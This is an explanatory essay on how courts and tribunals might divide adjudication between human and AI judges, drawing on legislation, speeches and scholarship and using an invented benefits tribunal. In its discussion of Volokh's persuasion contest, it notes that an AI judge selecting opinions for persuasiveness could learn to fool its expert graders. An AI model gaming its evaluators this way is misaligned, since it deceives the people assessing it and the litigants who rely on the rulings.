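# Dividing Decisions Between Human and AI Judges

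## What adjudication consists of and the two ways to divide it

Adjudication means deciding disputes and claims under legal rules. Judges do it, and so do arbitrators, tribunal members and the officers who decide whether someone gets a state benefit. In the past few years courts in several countries have handed pieces of this work to artificial intelligence. Some of them use language models, which can read a case file and write fluent legal prose about it. Others use older statistical tools that turn facts about a person into a score. A court that takes this step has to settle who does what. A human and a machine can work on the same decision, or each can have decisions of its own. The choice affects how often people get the wrong answer, and also whether the judge whose name stands on the ruling really made it. (The word "adjudicator" covers all of these deciders, and a machine too when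 it does the deciding.)

### The parts of a case

Reaching a judgment involves many steps. In an invented example, the law grants a payment to anyone who lost four weeks of work through illness, and a woman who cleans offices claims it.

The first step is intake, in which someone registers the claim, checks that the form is complete and on time, and sends it to the right desk. Much of this is clerical, but a misrouted claim may never reach a judge. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, classes the routing of cases as court management but the identification of urgent ones as a core judicial function.

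The next step is establishing the facts, which Paar (2026) divides into two jobs, taking the evidence and assessing it. For the cleaner, taking the evidence means getting her doctor's letter and her employer's shift records, and perhaps asking her questions. Assessing it means deciding what to believe when the letter says she was ill for five weeks but the records show her clocking in on day 20.

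Once the facts are established, the adjudicator applies the law to them. The statute may specify whether one shift in the middle breaks the four weeks. If it does not, the adjudicator has to decide what the rule means before applying it, and that interpretation may also apply to later claimants. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, treats the work of appellate judges as essentially this task of reaching a decision in accordance with the law on a given set of facts. Below the appellate level, judges must also establish the facts, which are often all that is in dispute.

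A claimant who wins needs a remedy. The cleaner's payment is a fixed sum, so there is nothing to choose, but in a personal injury claim the amount may be the only thing still in dispute. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, raised this example in a lecture in Edinburgh in April 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (Vos, 2026) reports that a group of French academics from Le Club des Juristes regards the assessment of injury damages as largely mechanical, provided the machine has every relevant recent ruling to work from. Sentencing is the equivalent step in a criminal case, and lawyers have argued for decades over how mechanical it should be.

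The adjudicator also gives reasons, so that the loser learns why she lost and a higher court has something to check. A good deal of this writing is drudgery. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a federal judge in Brazil, cite an IBM case study in which judges write almost the same judgment over and over. (IBM has software to sell here, but the complaint is easy to believe.)

The last stage is appeal, where another adjudicator reviews the ruling. Vos bases much of his case for human judges on whether a decision can be appealed. He says a government may use AI to set the amount of someone's pension because the pensioner can still challenge the result in court. A final judicial decision is the last chance to correct a mistake.

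### Blending and separation

*Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) sets out two basic ways to place a machine in this sequence, and almost any design is one of them or a mixture.

They call it blending when human and machine work together on the same stage of a decision. A court could require a paired human and AI decision wherever someone stands to lose life, liberty or property. Or it could put human oversight at the "front-end or back-end" of a decision, a role they compare to that of engineers who handle the data for a machine-learning system. Their example from current practice is the risk assessment, where a tool gives the judge a score and she decides whether to use it.

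Separation gives the human and the machine different decisions to make. The division can be by subject, as with a rule that bars automated judging in criminal cases. It can also be within a case. A machine might find certain kinds of fact while a human judge applies the law to them, or human appeal judges might make the rules while a machine applies them.

In the article, "front end" and "back end" describe where human oversight sits, rather than which stages of a case go to the machine and which to the human. The advisory score is a slightly awkward example of this oversight because the machine produces the score before the judge decides, which puts the human only at the back end. What a human at the front end of a legal decision would do remains vague, beyond the comparison with people who handle training data.

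The useful test for separation is whether the human can set aside the machine's output on the question the machine answered. A judge who may disregard a "high risk" label is still answering the risk question herself, with help, even though one could describe the arrangement as separation because the machine predicts and the human decides. If the law required her to accept the label and decide only what follows from it, she and the machine would each have a separate stage.

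From here on, blending means that a human and a machine both contribute to the same decision at the same stage. Separation means that each decides alone, at different stages or on different kinds of case. An advisory score, which is a number or category from a machine that the human judge may follow or ignore, counts as blending. In a paired decision, as defined here, a human and a machine each decide the same case without seeing the other's answer, and a rule settles disagreements. Re and Solow-Niederman do not say whether the human and AI in their pair are allowed to confer.

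Football already has something like both arrangements. A review of the article in Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, brings up the video assistant referee. The footage generally settles whether the ball went in. For penalties and sendings-off it only advises the referee, who keeps the final word. The cameras are the same, and the division of labour changes with the question. (Human officials watch the screens, so the comparison only goes so far.)

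Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, divides adjudication a little differently. In one model, the AI assists a human judge as a kind of permanent law clerk. In the other, AI handles the small cases and a dissatisfied party can appeal to a human. She adds that a court could combine them, so that a machine's first ruling is appealed to a human who has an AI assistant. The labels "separation" and "blending" then fit stages better than whole courts, because the first ruling is separation and the appeal is blending. Even without the assistant, the appeal involves some blending if the judge reads the machine's ruling before forming her own view.

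### Equitable and codified justice

Re and Solow-Niederman argue that whether to keep a human judge, even if a machine is cheaper and perhaps more accurate, depends on which kind of justice a court is supposed to deliver. Equitable justice is discretionary moral judgment fitted to the individual case, while codified justice is the uniform application of standard rules, with little discretion. Codified justice is much older than AI. According to Jotwell, Re and Solow-Niederman find precedents in the American federal sentencing guidelines and in the grids that officials use to decide disability benefits.

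Suppose the cleaner's employer begged her to come in on day 20, and she went home ill after two hours. A judge who applied codified justice strictly would refuse her claim, as they would refuse anyone else who worked during the four weeks. This is fair in that the same rule applies to claimants with a moving story or a good lawyer. A judge who applied equitable justice would consider that she lasted only two hours and pay her, but another judge might refuse the same claim.

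Machines suit codified justice. They are efficient and at least look impartial, so Re and Solow-Niederman expect courts that adopt them to become more standardized, most of all in criminal justice and on appeal, where people often put equitable justice first. They also argue that this shift changes which values people hold, which complicates any court's attempt to find a good design by experiment.

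They fear four results, quoted by Crootof, that each threaten something human judging supplies. Incomprehensibility threatens understanding, datafication threatens adaptation, disillusionment threatens trust, and alienation threatens participation.

The plainest concern is incomprehensibility, meaning that people cannot follow how a ruling was reached. Datafication means that the law comes to depend on whatever the data record. Remorse and sincerity are rarely recorded, so they tend to drop out. A fixed system also lacks the turnover of judges, which is one way the law keeps up with society. Disillusionment comes from comparing human judges with a machine. Their prejudices and inconsistencies become hard to ignore, and respect for the courts may fall even while rulings improve. Alienation means that people stop taking part. Few enjoy jury service, but it teaches citizens some law and gives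 them a share in governing, and replacing juries with a machine would end both.

The article argues for these four worries but does not measure them, and some have held up better than others. The typical court tool of 2019 returned a score. A language model in 2026 can return pages of reasons, and it can read the cleaner's own letter about day 20, which no dataset had a column for. Those reasons may not describe how the model produced its output, but they give the claimant something to read and dispute. The worries about incomprehensibility and datafication are therefore weaker, though not gone. The worry about participation would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake, and disillusionment would probably get worse as machines improved.

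Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledge that keeping a human role leaves more room for bias, arbitrariness and error, and costs more. They also concede that a badly chosen division could combine the worst of human and AI adjudication. It is unclear how much hope they place in dividing the work. In the body of the article, they suggest that some form of division may be the most promising response available, but in the abstract they put a larger role for government in the market for AI justice first.

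### Who decides in 2026

Courts mostly use machines to inform judges and write drafts. In April 2026, Vos spoke of "extensive usage of AI to inform judges taking decisions in China, Brazil and Argentina". He described machines that decide routine cases by themselves as a future development. He regards them as inevitable and expects courts to use them at first only where the parties agree.

Ferrari and colleagues give more detail on two of those countries. Brazilian courts are building their own generative systems for core judicial work, under rules that ban some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend. China's Same Type Case Reference system finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. American courts have been warier, partly because of early problems with risk assessment tools, and mostly run pilots and local experiments.

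England and Wales have gone less far. Briggs (2026), a UK Supreme Court justice, said in the May speech *AI and Civil Justice* that the civil courts use humans for both case management and adjudication, with almost no help from AI, "although that might be about to change". A tax tribunal judge has already used AI on a small scale. *AI and the civil justice system*, the law firm Burges Salmon's commentary on the speech, cites a 2025 ruling in which the judge disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did no legal research with AI.

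Private arbitration has gone further. In 2026, the American Arbitration Association introduced a process in which, according to the Daily Journal's *The agentic referee*, AI analyses the parties' submissions and prepares a draft award for a human arbitrator to review. This award is a machine draft, meaning a proposed ruling with reasons that a human can edit, adopt or reject.

Decisions made without a human are easier to find outside the courts. In 2019, Crootof pointed to companies that resolve customer complaints automatically and cities that rely on automated systems to issue citations for minor traffic violations. The largest figure in circulation is eBay's 60 million online dispute resolutions a year, which Vos cited in early 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. The article calls these outcomes "machine enabled", a looser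 term than "machine-decided", so some may be settlements that buyers and sellers reached themselves after the software put them in touch.

Full machine decision looks rare in courts for now, but China may be a large exception. The Nation (2026) reports a Chinese government claim that AI adjudicates millions of cases a year, including financial and product-liability disputes. It also reports that AI-judged cases in Beijing take 40 days on average and that litigants accept 98% of the rulings without appeal. If "adjudicates" means that no human decides, then full machine decision is common in China. But the claim is a government's account of its own courts. At national level, Ferrari and colleagues describe tools that find cases and write drafts, though they also mention regional "robojudges". The official total could include both cases where a judge signs a machine's draft and cases where a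 machine rules alone.

### An invented tribunal

We can compare the designs by applying each to the same imaginary tribunal. It receives 10,000 payment claims a year, all similar to the cleaner's, and answers each yes or no. A human deciding alone gets 10% of them (1,000 claims) wrong, and the machine alone gets 8% (800 claims) wrong. These figures are invented and are not estimates of how any real judge or system performs.

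The two totals don't show whether the human and the machine go wrong on the same claims. If the human also gets all 800 of the machine's errors wrong, both give the same wrong answer on those claims, and no method of choosing between their answers can correct them. If their errors never coincide, at least one of them is right on every claim, so a perfect method of choosing would make no errors, while a method that picked the wrong answer whenever the two differed would make 1,800. Dividing the work between the same two adjudicators can therefore produce better results than the better one alone or worse results than either.

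An error here means a decision that a careful panel, with the whole file and enough time, would have made the other way. Past rulings would be easier to obtain, since every court has plenty of them, but using them as the standard would miss the human judges' own errors. A machine that copied those judges perfectly would score no errors against their past rulings and 1,000 against the panel.

The panel's answers are still open to challenge, because careful people disagree about close claims. Suppose a second, equally careful panel would answer 3% of the claims differently. Those 300 claims would outnumber the 200 that separate the human from the machine. The disagreement would make both error counts less certain and would not necessarily reverse their order, but some of what the tribunal calls error would depend on who happened to sit on the panel.

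A file can also omit relevant facts. The cleaner may never have written down that she went home after two hours. A judge who asks her will find out and may award her payment, but a panel that reads only the file will then mark the judge's correct answer as a mistake. Using such a panel to measure accuracy therefore favours adjudicators that also work only from the file.

A deeper difficulty is that whoever appoints the panel chooses, at least in part, between codified and equitable justice before anyone counts errors. Jotwell describes adjudication as serving an interest in accurate decisions and an interest in just ones, and a decision can serve one without the other. A panel of strict rule-appliers would count every act of mercy as an error, while a panel that valued mercy would count the strict refusals as errors.

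Counting errors this way also gives each one equal weight. Suppose most of the human's 1,000 errors were payments to people who did not qualify, and most of the machine's 800 were refusals of people who did. Many people would prefer the human, even though the machine has the lower error rate.

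## Reserving whole kinds of case for human judges

The simplest way to divide work between human and AI judges is to reserve whole kinds of case for humans. A legislature might decide that only a person may convict or sentence, but let AI judges handle debts, refunds and parking fines. This avoids having to design a handover in the middle of a case. Someone still has to choose which kinds of case to reserve, and most people who want to reserve any would start with crime.

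### Why crime

There are several reasons for keeping criminal judging human, and they don't all support the same rule.

The obvious reason to reserve criminal cases for human judges is that a convicted person may go to prison. Village, an Irish magazine, reports that one participant in a study of AI in the courts would accept a "cheap and cheerful" tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but not for sending someone to prison or taking children into care. But high stakes alone are a reason to want whichever judge makes the fewest mistakes, and that could be the AI. They are a better reason for a second check, such as the paired decision that Re and Solow-Niederman suggested for cases where someone could lose life, liberty or property. The risk of prison also doesn't separate criminal cases from others very well, because immigration authorities detain people who have committed no offence,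 and many offences end in a fine.

The concern about blame is more specific to criminal cases. When a court convicts someone, it condemns her on behalf of the community, and many people feel that only a member of that community can do this. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen made a related argument in a 2014 manuscript that Volokh (2019) quotes at length in *Chief Justice Robots*. They hold that following a rule takes more than acting in line with it. A rule-follower has grown up among people who live by the rule and gives it moral weight, and a machine has not grown up this way. If they are right, a machine could reach the correct verdict every time without blaming anybody, so greater accuracy would not answer the objection. The objection is much weaker for minor offences, since few people feel condemned by a speeding ticket.

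Mercy poses problems for both human and AI judges. If a machine spared everyone who showed the same facts, its mercy would become another rule, and lawyers would learn to plead the right facts. If mercy stays with humans, it depends on which judge hears the case. Volokh cites evidence that judges' feelings about the people in front of them often influence their rulings, even where the law says they shouldn't. A supporter of codified justice would call this influence a defect, while someone who prefers equitable justice might consider some of it part of a judge's job.

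Jury service lets citizens take part in governing, which is a reason to protect jury trials. Those trials are rare. In the American states whose 2017 figures Volokh cites, the share of criminal filings that reached a jury ranged from 0.22% in Connecticut to 2.91% in New York. Prosecutors and defendants bargain with a possible jury trial in mind, so the right matters more than those figures suggest. But no citizen takes part in governing when a judge sets bail alone, so the value of participation can't explain why that judge has to be human.

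The last reason is that the state, which prosecutes and punishes, owes the prisoner somebody who made the decision and can account for it. Officials would be responsible for a machine judge too, but they would answer for buying the system rather than for the prisoner's sentence. Volokh worries that a developer that is often in court might rig its AI judge in its own favor. In criminal cases the most frequent litigant is the state, which would also be the developer's customer. The US Constitution gives federal judges life tenure and forbids cuts to their pay so that nobody can threaten their jobs or salaries, but a developer whose contract is up for renewal has no such protection. This reason seems the hardest to dismiss because it applies to crime in particular and doesn't depend on any view of what machines lack inside.

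Politicians sometimes raise a different worry, that AI would judge people on predictions. When Virginia's legislature debated AI in criminal justice in 2025, Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in the Senate, cited the film *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have yet to commit. According to WMRA (2025), a Virginia public radio station, he feared decisions based on what a machine predicted and "not what the person actually did". But judges who decide on bail or parole have always had to guess what someone will do next. McDougle's objection is a good argument against punishing people for predictions, whether a machine or a human makes them.

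### The machine that persuades

Volokh, an American law professor, thinks none of this should rule out machine judges in principle. He wrote his essay as a thought experiment, before software could write a passable judgment. He argues that courts should accept a program as a judge, however it works inside, if its opinions persuade expert readers at least as often as human judges' opinions do.

He proposes a contest to find out. The program and, say, ten average human performers all do the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which contestant is the machine. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average person it would replace. For a trial court that means an ordinary trial judge, and for the Supreme Court a respected appellate judge. (Volokh names the contest after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill.)

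When the contestants are judges, the panel members ask whether each opinion convinced them that the result was right, not just whether it was well crafted, because lawyers often praise arguments that don't persuade them. Volokh thinks a program that could write convincing opinions would need only one more part to become a judge. The program would write the best opinion it could for every possible outcome, compare them, and issue the most persuasive one.

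The machine would start as a staff attorney, with a judge checking each draft. If the judges almost never had to correct it, and it also passed the contest, the court would promote it to deciding cases alone, much as a law firm stops reviewing an associate's briefs once she makes partner. A single evaluation would then replace the review of each ruling. Volokh accepts that in the United States this would generally take a constitutional amendment, since the Constitution provides for human judges.

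Volokh answers most of the reasons for keeping criminal cases human. He argues that a panel that wants mercy can grade for it, and the winning machine will then produce merciful judgments even if no machine can be a merciful judge. On rule-following, he imagines Judge Hal, which runs on programmed legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against precedent. If the experts find Robby's opinions more faithful to the law, he doesn't think it matters that only Hal follows rules. He likewise treats oaths and personal honour as means of getting fair results. He adds that bias is easier to find in a machine, because a tester can give it the same case twice with the defendant's race changed and make it forget the first run, which nobody can do with a human judge.

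Volokh's argument is weakest where it treats persuasiveness as a measure of being right. He asks how anyone could call a judge bad at judging if it keeps persuading them that its rulings are correct. This is a fair question about a human judge, who mostly reaches her view before trying to persuade others of it. But Robby, the AI judge, picks one opinion out of millions, and a system that selects for persuasiveness will also select for whatever fools the panel. A court could check for this by having Robby argue both sides of the same case and showing each opinion to a different panel. If both panels were convinced, their conviction would be no evidence about who should have won. Volokh concedes that evaluators have biases and fall for fallacies, but replies that so do the people who choose human judges. That is true, but human candidates haven't trained on millions of attempts to persuade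 the people choosing them.

The argument also covers less of a criminal trial than it first appears to. Volokh limits persuasion to questions of law and of how law applies to facts, but most contested criminal trials are about what happened. A machine could therefore pass the persuasion contest without anyone knowing whether it can tell a lying witness from a mistaken one. To test a machine as a fact-finder, Volokh would give it recordings of witnesses in cases where the truth is known, perhaps because irrefutable evidence turned up later. He admits that these cases are not fully typical, since in many real disputes the truth is never established, but he asks why anyone should trust the machine less than a human on the unclear cases if it did as well on the clear ones. One possible reason is that the machine learned from something in the clear cases that the unclear ones lack. This possibility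 should be investigated, but it doesn't refute his argument.

A low rate of corrections is also ambiguous evidence for promotion, because judges who almost never change a draft may have found the drafts reliable or may have stopped reading them carefully. The blind contest helps here because its graders have no backlog to clear.

Volokh takes the practical danger of manipulation more seriously than any of the theoretical dangers. A single program might decide a large share of a jurisdiction's cases, or all of them, so corrupting it would be worth far more than bribing one judge. It may also have flaws that no human judge has, such as changing its ruling in response to particular wording. If the program were public, a rich litigant could run thousands of versions of a story through it to find such wording. In a criminal court, this would help defendants who can afford the search, and prosecutors,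 who could reuse what they learned in later cases. Volokh suggests running several independently built programs and requiring them to agree, which would make it harder to find wording that manipulates them all.

Another reply grants that an AI judge's output might be excellent but denies that output is what matters. Paar concludes that making room for AI judges would take a "radical reconceptualization" of the judiciary's role in democratic societies, and of law itself. If a criminal court exists partly so that citizens are judged by people who are answerable to them, then grading the opinions blind hides what the panel should be assessing. Volokh partly allows for this, saying that if the public won't accept machine judging as legitimate, perhaps because people believe human dignity requires a human hearing, that may be reason enough to reject it, even if their view isn't rational.

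He expects them to come round, as people did with in vitro fertilisation. In a 1969 American poll, 26% approved of IVF and 62% disapproved, but by 1978, 60% approved and 28% disapproved. However, the first IVF birth was in 1978, and a healthy baby is much easier to see than a correct verdict. Opinion on AI in judging also already varies between groups. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fine, Berthelot and Marsh in which Black participants rated AI-assisted judging as notably more legitimate and procedurally fair than White and Hispanic participants did. The study concerns judges who use AI tools, so it can't establish what people would think of a machine that rules alone, but it is evidence against the assumption that the public as a whole wants machines kept away from judging.

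### What the rules forbid

A rule can forbid a machine from deciding, or it can limit how far a human may rely on a machine's advice. These two kinds of rule are easy to confuse, and a small change in wording can turn one into the other.

Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored Virginia's House Bill 1642, told WVTF in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on tools that are often biased and opaque. An early draft of the bill said that a machine's recommendation could inform a criminal justice decision but could not be its sole basis, and that a human had to make the final decision. The version that both houses passed, which appears alongside the final text in the Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia House Bill HB1642* (2025), kept the main limit that no decision could be made "solely on the basis of a recommendation or prediction" from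 an AI tool.

The governor then proposed changes, and the "solely" clause was removed. The law in force, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) in the Code of Virginia, leaves each decision to the judicial officer or other person charged with making it, and forbids any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". It covers bail, prosecution, adjudication, sentencing, probation, parole, supervision and rehabilitation, so it binds prosecutors and parole officers as well as judges. Anyone affected may challenge the use of a machine's recommendation by any means the law already permits.

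A judge who detains or releases every defendant exactly as the tool recommends, and reads nothing else, would have broken the law under the "solely" version. Under the enacted version, she can reply that a human was involved. A defendant might argue that she merely signed the decision and didn't make it, and a court may one day agree, but the text no longer settles the point in his favor. Virginia has therefore barred machines from making criminal decisions alone but placed very little limit on machine advice. The difference is easy to miss, and MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Virginia*, a guide to the state's AI laws, still describes the law in the "solely" wording that the legislature dropped.

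In April 2018, a committee of the French National Assembly passed *Amendement No CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which rewrote part of a data protection bill. Under the amendment, a court decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour may not be based on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. Any other decision with legal or similarly significant effects may not be based *solely* on such processing, a limit much like Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

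The word "sole" appears only in the second part. On a natural reading, a French judge who has to assess a person's conduct may not base her decision even partly on a personality profile, whereas an official outside the courts may use one along with other grounds. This is stricter on machine advice than anything in Virginia's law, and it applies beyond criminal cases. It would stop a family judge from relying on software that scored a father's temperament, for example. But it doesn't bar machine judges. By its own terms, it would not stop a machine from convicting a shoplifter on camera footage, because the footage is evidence of what he did and involves no evaluation of his personality. Other French law may well prevent that.

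Brazil's ban on predicting reoffending from personality traits has a similar target. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the ban belongs to a scheme that, like the EU AI Act, prohibits some uses of AI and requires safeguards for others it classes as high-risk. Such a scheme sorts tools by what they do, so a court can be allowed to use one tool but not another in the same case.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is freedom to choose what follows once the facts are settled, while a margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether the legal condition is met. Section 35a applies to public authorities and not to court judgments,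 but much of what it covers is adjudication in the sense used here, because officials decide people's claims under legal rules.

A 2024 bill before the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, illustrates both conditions with examples from aviation. A planned change to the aviation act would provide for automated fee notices, but the authority still could not issue them because the fee schedule set a range and somebody had to choose a figure within it. Certificates of competence for drone pilots did not meet the other condition because no provision authorised a machine to handle them.

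The authority can solve the fee problem by keeping a human to pick the figure, or the government can solve it by replacing the range with a fixed fee. A fixed fee is cheaper to run, but then nobody can charge a hard-up applicant less. A rule that reserves discretion for humans thus gives lawmakers a reason to abolish discretion. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* predicts this turn towards codified justice, but here the pressure comes from a rule that appears to protect against it.

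### Fields open to machines

Germany has let machines decide some routine matters alone. Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows the regional broadcaster to issue broadcasting fee notices fully automatically, but only where there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment to protect. The notices are also routine, which makes them more suitable for automation.

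Tax and social security work differently. In *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, a lecture on algorithmic decisions by public bodies, Guckelberger (2024) explains that authorities in these fields may automate fully unless something in the individual case gives a reason for an official to handle it. Under such a rule, a machine could pay most claims at the invented tribunal, but the cleaner's account of day 20 would be a reason to pass her file to a person. That would happen only if something flagged her file as unusual.

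Volokh expected AI judges to come first in private arbitration, where the parties can agree to use them, since many businesses care more about time and money than about a human hearing. He thought even consumer groups might agree. They and the business side could settle on a set of test cases with acceptable results, run the AI arbitrator through them, and endorse it if it passed. He also thought AI could help with narrow side disputes, such as which documents one party must hand over, while a human judge keeps the main case.

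Practice so far has been more cautious. Parties to an arbitration could agree to almost anything, but at the American Arbitration Association, the best-known arbitration body in the United States, the AI only drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it.

In *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System*, Buckland (2025), a former UK justice secretary, assumes that artificial general intelligence will arrive within a decade. He asks whether growing familiarity with AI will lead more people to consent to automated decisions in justice, and answers with "a resounding yes". Even so, he argues that a state system that guarantees fairness and independence will remain particularly important for crime, arrangements for children and disputes about reputation.

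If consent can open arbitration to AI judges, perhaps a criminal defendant should be able to consent to one too. Someone who has spent a year in custody awaiting trial might gladly accept a machine's verdict next week. If the bar on AI verdicts in criminal cases exists to protect the defendant's liberty or his chance of mercy, there is a case for letting him waive it. But the jury's role and the state's duty to answer for punishment also belong to the public, so he can't waive those by himself. His consent may also mean little when the alternative is another year in a cell, and a bar that defendants could waive would probably protect mainly those who were able to wait.

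### Cases near the line

Immigration detention is the clearest problem for a rule that reserves "criminal cases" for human judges. A detainee loses her liberty, sometimes for months, and the state is both her opponent and her jailer, but she has no criminal charge against her and no jury. Virginia's list would not protect her even if the state ran such detention, because it covers only decisions about "criminal offenders". Yet two of the reasons for having human judges in criminal cases, liberty and the state's duty to answer, apply fully to her. A legislature that accepts those reasons should reserve detention cases as well as criminal ones.

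People, including Buckland and the participant in Village, still group child custody with criminal trials, though it has almost none of their features. A custody decision is mostly a forecast of how a child will do with each parent. Nobody finds out how the child would have done with the other parent, so there are no known right answers to test a machine against. Volokh's persuasion contest doesn't solve this problem. When he discusses judges who develop the law, he concedes that evaluators have limited foresight, and that a machine that persuades them with predictions may only be reflecting their own errors. He would still use the contest, as the best measure available. That seems a weak basis for removing the human judge from decisions about a child's home, particularly since a parent may want to be questioned and to respond.

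Eviction is too broad a category to be either reserved for human judges or opened to machines as a whole. A claim for unpaid rent can require only counting missed payments and checking the notice period, which a machine can do. If the law lets the judge give a tenant more time because she has just lost her job, the decision involves discretion, and a rule on the German model would send the case to a human. In an eviction for bad behaviour, someone has to decide which neighbour to believe. Reserving all evictions would take up judges' time with arithmetic, while opening them all would let a machine rule on a family's last plea to stay in its home. Tenants who never reply would face a further danger, because a machine would decide from the landlord's file alone and nobody would think to check whether the letters had reached the right address.

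Civil fines are at the other end of the scale. The sum is usually small and often fixed, hardly anyone feels morally condemned, and the driver can contest the ticket. A draft law published by the Austrian Parliament would allow fully automated written decisions in general administrative procedure and under the act on administrative penalties, which are mild but still punishments. This seems acceptable when the fine has no further consequences. It becomes a problem when an unpaid fine leads to a lost licence or a few days in jail, because a machine will then have taken the first step towards a loss of liberty. It would be sensible to require a human decision at that later step, with power to reopen the original fine.

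### What a reserved subject costs

At the invented tribunal, the human gets 10% of claims wrong and the machine 8%. Suppose that in 2,000 of the 10,000 claims a year somebody alleges that the claimant lied, and that the tribunal reserves these for the human because being called a liar by an official is close to a conviction. The machine takes the other 8,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

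If each one's accuracy is the same for every kind of claim, the human makes 200 errors and the machine 640, for a total of 840, compared with 800 if the machine decided every claim. The reservation adds 40 wrong decisions a year, and people who support it on principle should be willing to say that it is worth those errors.

The result changes if the machine is bad at judging honesty. Say it gets 15% of the lying cases wrong and 6.25% of the rest, which still makes 800 errors overall. The human gets 10% of both kinds wrong, as before. Reserving the lying cases for the human now leaves 200 human errors and 500 machine errors, and the total of 700 is lower than either would make alone. A tribunal that knows only the two overall error rates can't tell which of these situations it is in.

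Delay also does serious harm in criminal courts. Buckland puts the backlog in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, at over 70,000 cases, up from about 45,000 before the pandemic. Victims and witnesses can wait several years to give evidence, and their memories fade in the meantime. Buckland says one of the main causes is the time it takes people to go through digital evidence by hand. He wants software for that and for administrative work, but he doesn't conclude that machines should decide guilt. If he is right about the cause, courts can shorten the queue considerably while leaving verdicts to people.

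The reservation also works only if the tribunal can recognize the cases it covers, and some look routine at first. The cleaner's claim raises a question about her honesty only when her employer's records show her at work on day 20. Suppose intake misses 200 of the 2,000 lying cases and leaves them with the machine. If the machine gets 15% of these cases wrong and human judges get 10% wrong, this adds only ten wrong decisions to the 700. But a machine will have ruled on the honesty of 200 people, which the tribunal set out to prevent.

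## Splitting a single case into human and machine stages

Instead of assigning each claim to either a human or a machine, a tribunal can give the machine part of every claim. The machine might register the cleaner's form and go through her employer's shift records, and a judge might then decide whether the cleaner gets her money. This counts as separation only if the judge treats the machine's part as settled. Whether the judge can sensibly do that depends on where the tribunal divides the claim.

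### Where a case comes apart

Some parts of a case can be separated from the rest and given entirely to a machine, such as whether a form arrived before the deadline. The tribunal can write that question down before any claims come in, anyone can check the answer against the date stamp, and nothing the judge learns later about the cleaner's illness will make her want to ask it differently. What happened on day 20 is harder to hand over, because nobody knows quite what to ask until they know what the answer will be used for.

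The obvious split, between finding the facts and applying the law to them, doesn't match how judges work. A judge starts thinking about what the law might mean when she first opens the papers, and those thoughts shape the questions she puts to a witness. After hearing the answers, she may go back to the statute. Her ruling then sets out the facts first and the law second, even though she worked on them together.

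Suppose a machine has to establish whether a cleaner worked on a particular day, and it correctly reports that she clocked in. Nothing would prompt it to check when she clocked out unless somebody had already noticed that the law might treat an abandoned shift differently. That is a legal question, and somebody has to raise it during the fact-finding for it to be useful. Separating fact-finding from legal judgment works much better where the legislature has already listed the facts that matter, such as the claimant's age or the number of weeks she paid contributions.

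A court could also reverse the arrangement, so that a human officer hears the witnesses and finds the facts, and a machine applies the law to them. The cleaner still speaks to a person. However, an officer who knows the formula can choose findings that produce the outcome she wants. If any shift within the four weeks means refusal, and she thinks the cleaner deserves the money, she can record that the cleaner "attended but did not work". She then exercises her discretion through the findings of fact, where nobody will ask her to justify it.

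Splitting a case also lets mistakes accumulate. Suppose a machine gets the facts right in 95% of the invented tribunal's 10,000 claims, and a human who trusts those facts applies the law correctly 95% of the time. Each has half the error rate of a human who decides whole cases alone and gets 10% wrong. But 500 claims go wrong on the facts and another 475 go wrong on the law, so the total could be as high as 975, against 1,000 for the human alone. In practice it would be slightly lower, since two mistakes sometimes cancel out. Each stage has to be much more accurate than the undivided process for the split to help much.

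Re and Solow-Niederman suggest that human appeal judges could make the rules while machines apply them, but this division has a different weakness. Crootof argues that even laws that look simple are full of ambiguity, and gives the example of several groups of programmers who had to automate the enforcement of New York's speed limits. Someone has to decide whether one mile an hour over the limit counts, and whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or several. If the appeal judges haven't settled these questions, the programmer has to, and so makes part of the rule.

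A language model can decide whether the cleaner's two hours count as "worked" without a programmer first defining the word. But the rule still leaves the meaning open, so the model has to interpret it, perhaps in the same way for thousands of claimants, and no appeal judge has reviewed its interpretation.

Crootof's main worry about this kind of system is what she calls technological-legal lock-in. Courts in common law countries change the law by applying it to new cases, and a rule is harder to change once it is written into software. Her argument fits the systems of 2019 better than those of 2026, because an official can now alter a model's instructions in an afternoon. But the law could still stagnate, because appeal judges can revise a rule only when a case shows them that it works badly, and if machines apply the rules, the judges will see only the cases that somebody brings to them.

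### From organising a file to drafting a ruling

In practice, most courts are separating the preparation of a file from the judging of it. It's hard to say where preparation ends, because AI tools for judges range by degrees from one to the other.

At the lowest level, AI only helps organise the case. Before a hearing, a chatbot can explain to the cleaner how to claim, and other software can sort what she sends in. During the case, software can turn scanned pages into searchable text, find documents that meet a criterion set by the judge, or transcribe the hearing live. Afterwards, it can put the ruling into a template and remove names for publication. None of this is meant to add anything to the substance of the case. Everyone in the room can also correct mistakes in the live transcript on the spot, because they heard what was said.

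Summarising gives the model a larger role. The model condenses a medical report or a line of earlier rulings so that the judge needn't read them in full. Even a faithful summary, which adds nothing to the original, leaves most of it out.

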